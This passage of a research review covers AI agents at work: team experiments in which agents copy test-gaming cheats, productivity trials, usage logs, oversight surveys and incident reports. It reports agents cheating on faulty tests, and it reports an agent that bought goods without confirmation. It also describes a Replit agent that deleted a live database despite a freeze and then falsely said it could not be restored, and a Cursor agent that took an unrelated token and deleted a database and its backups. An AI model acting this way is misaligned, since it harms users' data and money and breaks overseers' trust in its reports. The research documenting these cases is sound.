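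Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Software marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

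Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Agents can learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass, so these agents may have been copying a method. The label also matters, since identical code spread much more when it was marked as accepted in the record.

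The effect of a warning depended on its timing. When an honest agent named the faulty test in the team's chat and the record had no labels, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record listed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first of two problems, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends a great deal on the task.

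How an agent responds to an accepted cheat also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Other Claude models may not do the same, since Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), cited by Vaid, found that the earlier Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Repeated runs of a single agent can badly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team. But Vaid's rates don't measure how often cheating spreads among agents in real work, where most tests are sound. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a test that honest code had to fail. Vaid's main practical suggestion is to mark work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

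## Experiments and workplace studies: what agents do to people's output

Most agents work for someone who has to explain the task, wait, check the result and repair it. Doing all this can take longer than doing the job by hand. Suppose a person would need *h* minutes alone, and an agent succeeds with probability *p*. If explaining, waiting and checking take *s*, *w* and *c* minutes, and the person starts again from scratch after a failure, the expected time with the agent is

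*s* + *w* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

This is less than *h* only if *s* + *w* + *c* < *ph*. For a one-hour task that the agent completes half the time, the overhead has to stay under 30 minutes. In practice, people can often salvage part of a failed attempt, and waiting wastes little time if they have other work to do. But an error that gets past the check may take far longer than *h* to fix later. Benchmarks estimate only *p*, so researchers have to study people at work to measure the rest.

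### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed real bugs and features to work on in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

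On the AI tasks, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor's code editor, which includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. They had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI to split the work into more pieces or produce longer code couldn't improve the result.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
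| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The measured slowdown has a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, but they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after many hours of using it. This is probably because they did each task only once, either with or without AI, and never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

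The screen recordings show that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI also slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. In the inequality above, people who know a million-line project intimately have a small *h*, and an agent without their unwritten knowledge has a low *p*.

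Becker and colleagues measured the slowdown with early-2025 tools, which came before most of the growth in time horizons, and they warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap between measured and perceived speed may persist with newer tools, which is a reason for caution about self-reports such as the median threefold speedup in a May survey by METR (2026).

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

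METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In its February 2026 update, METR called the data an unreliable signal of the true effect.

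The main problem was that the coin flip could require a developer to work without AI, which many no longer wanted to do. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Holding back tasks like these can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts the time by 5% on eight of them and by 90% on the other two. The overall saving is 22%, but if the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

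METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much larger. The refusals show only that developers expected AI to help a great deal, as the developers in the first trial had. Assigning each developer to work only with AI or only without it would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but would make recruitment even harder.

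### A company that ordered its output doubled

Studies based on company records avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company that did not limit spending on AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

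The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Developers had started using AI in different months, which let the researchers estimate how much of the increase came from AI. They compared each developer's change in output with the change in the same month among colleagues whose AI use had not changed (staggered difference-in-differences). Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at the amount of use typical in April 2026.

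The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for all developers at once. AI may have caused some of that rise too, for instance through automated code review, which affected everyone. He and colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09 in total.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Heavy users of AI roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may also use AI more because they have more to do. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. This fits METR's first trial, where the projects averaged about ten years old.

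The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, but the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

The stable share of reversals is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it wouldn't reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. An earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, by some of the same researchers, found a short-term gain in speed and a long-term increase in complexity. Spending also grew faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

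### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code becomes software that people use. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

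The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved batch of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents supervised in real time (2025) | Agents working unattended (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
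| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured |

The study's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are roughly the sums of these rows. The autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted it in 2022, so no single group showed the whole increase. Agents alone account for about 143% more commits and 20% more releases.

These figures are also averages of each person's percentage change, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. With supervised agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. The release figures cover only the minority of developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool. That could explain some of the gap between the gains in commits and in releases, but Demirer and colleagues report that gains get smaller at stages closer to release for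 developers at every level of earlier activity.

Some of the rise may come from people adopting tools when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Those developers' commits were still up 23% months later, compared with 109% for supervised agents.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that human work at later stages holds back the gains from faster coding. In their model, if one stage's output grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

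*G* = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the material it receives, and *ρ* reflects how easily extra material can replace human effort. The autocomplete results fit best with *θ* = 0.75 and *ρ* = −3. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. After all five later stages, the increase in releases would be about 9%.

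The measured gain from autocomplete was 10%, so in this model, writing code even faster would add almost no further gain. The larger gains from agents would have to come from help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The model is only a rough guide, since it fits two parameters to five numbers and assumes that every stage works the same way.

At the company in He and colleagues' study, pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers, which shows what such a bottleneck can look like. Reviewing may also get harder if programmers understand less of their own code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot that left them to write the code. The agent made them more productive but harmed their understanding. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well.

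Part of the gap may have other causes. Agents tend to write wordier code, which raises the line count without adding anything to release. Releases also take time, and their number rose gradually after adoption, so a longer study might find a larger increase.

More software is reaching app stores, but it isn't getting more use. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no time to find and try them, and the data fit either explanation. App store figures also exclude software that companies build for their own use.

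### Customer service and advertising

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in customer service at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. In August 2024, Alibaba assigned 302 workers to serve some customers themselves and supervise an agent that handled standard requests from others. Another 345 workers worked without the agent.

Average chat length fell by 3.2% overall, with no clear change in customer ratings. The effect was small partly because standard requests made up only 6% of chats. Those chats became 16.8% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The other chats became 1.8% shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers had fewer chats to handle themselves and gave the remaining customers more attention.

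The researchers also compared chats that the agent started with similar ones that people handled throughout.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
| Software called in the worker because the request was too hard | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
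| Software called in the worker because the customer was upset | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |

The agent finished only about a third of its chats alone, but the time saved on those outweighed the delays in the rest. Worker takeovers went worst when the customer was already upset. The worker then wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution, and the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to get in touch again about the same problem. These effects were smaller when workers chose to step in, which they tended to do earlier.

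These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall results because the trial randomised workers, not how their chats went. The chats that upset customers may have been harder from the start. Chat length also measures the customer's time better than the worker's, since workers typically handle about three chats at once.

In Ju and Aral (2025), *Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2,234 people made advertisements in randomly assigned teams, either with other people or with AI agents. The teams with AI produced 50% more ads per worker. Their ads had better text but worse images, and were more alike. When the researchers ran the ads on X, those with better text got more clicks, and those with better images cost less per click. The experiment compared an agent with a human teammate, so it doesn't show how much an agent would help someone working alone.

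### How the method changes the answer

The estimate of AI's effect depends heavily on the comparison, even within one company. He and colleagues' data give several answers.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer, as a multiple |
| --- | --- |
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Users against colleagues in the same month, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.46 |
| The same comparison, averaged over all months of AI use | 1.22 |
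| Users against colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, averaged | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

The before-and-after figure also reflects everything else that changed, such as pressure from the target. The comparisons between colleagues remove whatever affected everyone, including any benefit from AI that everyone shared. They still can't rule out that developers made other changes to how they worked in the month they adopted AI. The estimates in the last row are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think they are too low, because these methods treat the steep rise of early 2026 as a general change over time rather than an effect of AI.

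Randomisation removes most of these doubts, but the result still depends on what the researchers count. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026), combines trials at three companies that gave a random selection of developers an autocomplete tool. Across 4,867 developers, output rose by 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. That interval is about as wide as the one in METR's trial with 16 people, which gained precision by comparing tasks done by the same people and adjusting for their forecasts. But timing tasks chosen in advance misses work that people take on only because AI has made it easy, whereas counting output includes it.

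The results conflict less when expressed in the same units. Taking 19% longer per task means completing 16% fewer tasks an hour, and METR's later figures of 4% and 18% less time per task mean completing 4% and 22% more tasks an hour. The 12% gain that He and colleagues found at adoption falls between the two later figures. Demirer and colleagues found a much larger increase, 65% more pull requests, but among people who chose to adopt agents, many of whom had been contributing little public code.

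Researchers still disagree about why the gains grow. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, and that AI users gained no clear extra advantage after any of three model releases. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The increase in their commits first shrank and levelled off, then grew sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 was released, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice.

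The company study is weak evidence that new models have no effect, because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. The GitHub study compares people with others from a year earlier, so other changes in late 2025 could have contributed to its result. Randomly giving some developers an older model would help separate the effect of practice from that of model quality, and developers might object to this less than to working without AI.

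## Usage logs and surveys: how agents are deployed

In the workplace studies, a major drawback of using agents was the time people spent supervising them. Usage logs and surveys give some idea of how much people supervise agents in ordinary use. Logs record what people did, but usually with only one company's products. Surveys cover many companies but rely on respondents' own accounts.

### Anthropic's logs

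Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the interface that outside developers use to build on Claude. These calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link one call to the next, so it sees single actions rather than whole tasks. The second covers interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so Claude classified them.

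A turn in Claude Code begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the new users lowered the figure.

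The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It also cites METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, since METR measures how long tasks take humans.

Claude Code use by Anthropic's own staff provides somewhat better evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But the models also improved during those months, so this doesn't show that people had been supervising the earlier models too closely.

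Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step. They may also be setting harder tasks.

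These comparisons cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The counts don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

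In the sample from outside developers, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest, probably because approving each of several hundred steps is impractical. A manual check showed that Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are probably too high. But a customer's staff may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

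Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but the share of tasks that include such a call could be much higher. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, about 55% of tasks with 100 calls would contain at least one.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Counting calls exaggerates the share of coding, because coding agents edit files and rerun tests many times. If a coding task took 100 calls and a customer-service request took five, coding would account for about 95% of the calls even if there were equal numbers of each.

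### Who decides what

Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt led Claude to take around ten actions on average, though sometimes more than 100.

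Claude did more per prompt for people who knew the subject. It took about five actions and wrote 600 words per prompt for users the classifier rated as novices at the task, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. Expertise here means knowing the problem and need not include programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce.

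Novices reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or above did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the rest. Occupation made little difference. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

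Some of the link between expertise and success may come from how they were measured. A model rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly for other reasons could make its user look more expert.

The work also changed over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together doubled to about 20%. The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says such use is a substantial share of activity, and agents probably have the most autonomy there.

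### Browsers and code repositories

Browser agents get a different mix of work. The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in agent can click and type on web pages. In 2025, Yang and colleagues, from Harvard and Perplexity, analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet and its agent. Productivity and learning, the two largest topics, made up 57% of requests to the agent. Two narrower categories, coursework and shopping, made up 22%. Personal use accounted for 55% of requests, work for 30% and education for 16%. So software engineering makes up a large share of agents' work with Claude partly because of who builds on Claude.

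*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, notes that use of Perplexity, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude website rises with a country's income per person. It also warns that existing studies concentrate on American platforms, so little is known about how people use agents on Chinese ones.

GitHub is a useful source because outsiders can inspect its records. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers produced with Claude Code for 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them, compared with 91% of similar requests by people. Nearly 55% of the accepted agent-assisted requests needed no further changes, so about 46% of all agent-assisted requests were accepted as submitted.

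This acceptance rate is much higher than in METR's review, where maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, but the two results are not directly comparable. The developers on GitHub chose what to submit and could revise it after comments, while METR's maintainers judged an agent's first attempt. In a larger dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents, which Li and colleagues assembled in 2025, projects also accepted agents' work less often than people's.

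*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) examines which occupations adopt agents, using agent configuration files on GitHub. Better-paid occupations tended to adopt more, but those that require a master's degree or higher adopted less than those that require a bachelor's. Adoption was more strongly associated with whether current AI tools could handle an occupation's tasks than with wages or education.

Logs from one company are also weak evidence of how agents are used elsewhere. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) compares three groups of Codex users: individuals, organisations and OpenAI's own employees. The study suggests that the employees show what use may look like when there are few obstacles to adoption, but it also says they don't represent a typical organisation. They know the models well, share tips and have no usage limits. Much of their work is also close to the systems they are building,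 which won't become true of a hospital or an insurer even if agents get much cheaper.

### Agents that companies build themselves

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied systems that usage logs rarely show in full. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so some of the best-known results are based on few answers. The intervals in the table are rough estimates of sampling error.

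| Finding | Share | Based on | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers | 56% to 79% |
| Team uses ready-made models without further training | 70% | 20 interviews | 48% to 85% |
| Agent follows a predefined workflow | 80% | 20 interviews | 58% to 92% |
| Team has no benchmark of its own | 75% | 20 interviews | 53% to 89% |
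| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 survey answers | 57% to 86% |

The intervals assume random samples, but these samples weren't random. The researchers began their interviews with teams in their professional network and distributed the survey through events, an online course and social media. The study also covers only systems that reached users, so it can't show what went wrong in abandoned projects.

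Many of these systems are closer to workflows than to agents, by Schluntz and Zhang's distinction. One system, which helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model determines only how to do each step. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with rigorous automatic checks.

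The step limits are also tight, since 47% of agents took fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Many of these agents have a deliberate limit, whereas Claude Code averaged about ten actions per prompt but could take well over 100.

The builders made little use of the training methods that have greatly improved the underlying models. Only one of the 20 teams, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Teams told Pan and colleagues that training takes a lot of work, which they may have to repeat when a new model comes out. Prompts can also depend on how a particular model behaves, and one team kept older models running because newer ones broke its workflow. But prompts are quick to rewrite, and 79% of surveyed systems used prompts written by hand, sometimes with a model's help.

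Two-thirds of the surveyed systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, which was still much faster than the people who had done the work before. The teams using the most expensive models considered the cost negligible compared with the salaries of doctors or senior engineers.

Evaluation was much harder. A compiler and a test suite can check a coding agent's work, but a team building an insurance agent may learn of an error only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling data to test their agents. About half of the surveyed systems used a second model as a judge, but every interviewed team that did this also had people review some results. Typically, the judge sent low-confidence answers to an expert, who also checked a random sample of the rest.

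These problems help explain why reliability ranks as the main difficulty. In the survey, 38% of respondents chose "core technical performance" as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. That category also includes robustness and scalability, so the survey alone can't show how much of the 38% is about reliability. In the interviews, seven teams said they didn't have enough test cases and relied on expert review in the meantime, five said errors increased as tasks became more complex, and five said they had trouble connecting agents to older systems with existing security rules.

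Teams put unreliable agents into production by limiting the damage the agents could do. One agent investigates software incidents and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change anything in the live system. Others make changes in an isolated copy, which go live only after the copy passes fixed checks. Another has only the permissions of the employee using it. About half of the surveyed systems serve a company's own staff, who can notice mistakes more easily than customers can.

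Pan and colleagues suggest that human oversight may remain a design principle even as models improve. Their data can't show whether it will, because the models they studied date from 2025 and several of the limits on agents were responses to those models' errors. In Anthropic's coding logs, experienced users approve fewer steps in advance. But software is easy to test, and people in other fields may be slower to stop requiring approval.

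### Do companies trust agents to change live systems?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed companies in June, July and August 2026 about how they test agents. It asked whether they would let an agent put a code or system change into production after automated tests but no human review. In July, 75% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or were building towards it. The figure fell to 56% in August, according to Plumb (2026) in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.

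The samples were small. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at companies with autonomous agents. Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the July survey, gives a total of 108 respondents. About 91 of them worked at companies with autonomous agents, if the share was the same as in August. For random samples of these sizes, the margin of error on the change would be about 13 percentage points, so a fall of 19 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

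But the respondents were volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and each month's group was separate. From July to August, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies rarely adopt software that quickly, so the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

A larger share of the August respondents had the final say on buying AI (53%, up from 44%), but this can't explain the fall. These buyers were more permissive than average in both months, so having more of them should have pushed the figure up. Among these buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

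VentureBeat's June survey, *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), gives its results as shares of all respondents, including those without autonomous agents, so the comparable August figure is 47%, not 56%.

| Share of all respondents | June (157 people) | August (140 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 34% | 27% |
| Are building towards it within a year | 33% | 20% |
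| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The share of companies planning to allow unreviewed changes fell by more than the margin of error, which is reasonable evidence that VentureBeat's respondents became more cautious in their plans. The surveys are weak evidence that companies withdrew permissions they had already given, because the fall in the share that already allow such changes is within the margin of error.

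In August, 61% of respondents who test agents before release said that in the past year at least one AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer. The comparable June figure was about 54% (50% of all respondents), so the apparent rise could easily be noise. In June, only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation. About half monitored only whether their agents were running, and 23% checked the quality of answers as they went out.

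Renascence reports that in July, companies whose agents had failed were moving faster than others to remove human review. This may be because the heaviest users of agents have both more failures and more reason to automate.

Earlier surveys found the opposite trend. According to PYMNTS (2026), a payments news site, companies' resistance to giving agents active permissions fell between August and November 2025, to 63.3% of product leaders. No survey has followed the same companies from then until late 2026, so it is unclear whether caution has returned or the surveys reached different people.

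### What other surveys agree on

Survey results on how much companies trust agents depend heavily on what respondents are asked. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half said their AI could take actions independently. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in Fortune that, in a survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core business processes. These results are compatible, since a company can let an agent sort its email without trusting it with the payroll.

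Both surveys suggest that companies see a need for limits. In the larger one, 87% of respondents pointed to a gap in approval and control. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a similar result from a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The 1,100 respondents reported a sharp rise in the use of agents at work, but most of their organisations limited the agents' autonomy, and 82% of respondents worried about accuracy and security. These findings agree with the interviews by Pan and colleagues and with the safeguards visible in Anthropic's logs, so narrow permissions and human approval are probably common.

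Surveys by vendors warrant more caution, especially when the results support their products. Anthropic found in its own survey that 57% of organisations had deployed agents for multi-stage workflows, including 16% for processes that span several teams. "Deploy" can cover anything from a small trial to a system that thousands of people use, and the figure doesn't measure how often a person steps in. Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software, sponsored the survey of 603 leaders.

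The same problem affects the claim that companies must prepare their data before agents become useful. Hale (2026), in *'The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem'*, covers a report that attributes poor trust in agents to data problems and rushed deployment. TechRadar's tags for the article include Boomi, a company that sells software for connecting business data. The claim is still plausible, because Pan and colleagues independently found teams struggling with older systems and spending months on labelled data.

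It is less clear how much a company has to reorganise its work. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) argues that the rewards will probably depend on redesigning workflows and processes, a service Deloitte sells. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had instead fitted agents into existing business processes. Their systems reached users without a full redesign, though the study doesn't show whether a redesign would have made them more valuable.

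### Three named deployments

*The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that IBM's human resources agent handles 94% of employees' queries and that IBM is tripling its graduate hiring. An internal help desk suits an agent because many questions repeat and staff can ask a person if an answer seems wrong. But the 94% includes any queries the agent answered incorrectly, and the remaining 6% may take much more than 6% of the work.

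Kroger, an American grocery chain, plans a more limited use of agents. PYMNTS's *Enterprises Rapidly Adopt Agentic AI After Months of Caution* describes how the company would use Google's Gemini agent tools to turn a request for vegan tomato soup into a basket of ingredients. Mistakes should do little harm as long as the shopper checks the basket before paying.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, went much further with its customer-service assistant in 2024. Hitachi Vantara, which sells data storage, recounts that after a month the assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and, by Klarna's account, doing the work of 700 full-time staff with similar customer satisfaction. Klarna stopped hiring and laid off workers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had focused too much on cutting costs and that service had suffered, and it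 began hiring people again. They now work alongside the AI system and take the complex cases. The early figures could have been accurate and still misleading, because an assistant that handles the easiest two-thirds of chats well may handle the rest badly.

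## Incident reports: how deployed agents have failed

Klarna's customer service declined over months, and the company could repair it by hiring people, but an agent with access to payments or databases can cause damage in one step. Reports of such failures often include details missing from logs and surveys, such as which passwords the agent had and which safeguard failed.

### An unapproved purchase

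Soon after OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery services, which also let it use the credit cards stored there. According to Fowler's article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. While Fowler was away, Operator bought a dozen for $13.19, plus delivery, a tip and other fees. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the total as $31.43, but Operator reported $19.68.

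Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert, after it had gone through. OpenAI had meant Operator to ask for confirmation before buying anything, but admitted that the agent "occasionally" didn't. The company promised stricter confirmation rules and better detection of ambiguous requests.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered the agent to freeze all changes and, by SaaStr's count, warned it eleven times in capital letters. But nothing in the software enforced the freeze. Lemkin hadn't realised that the development and live versions shared a database, and the agent could write to it.

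The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data was impossible, but Lemkin recovered it manually. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a machine-written database entry, still calls the loss permanent. Replit announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, so it can't delete the original that way even if it ignores an instruction.

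PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a login problem during a routine task in a test copy of the product. Without asking, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the account. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

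The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records and emails.

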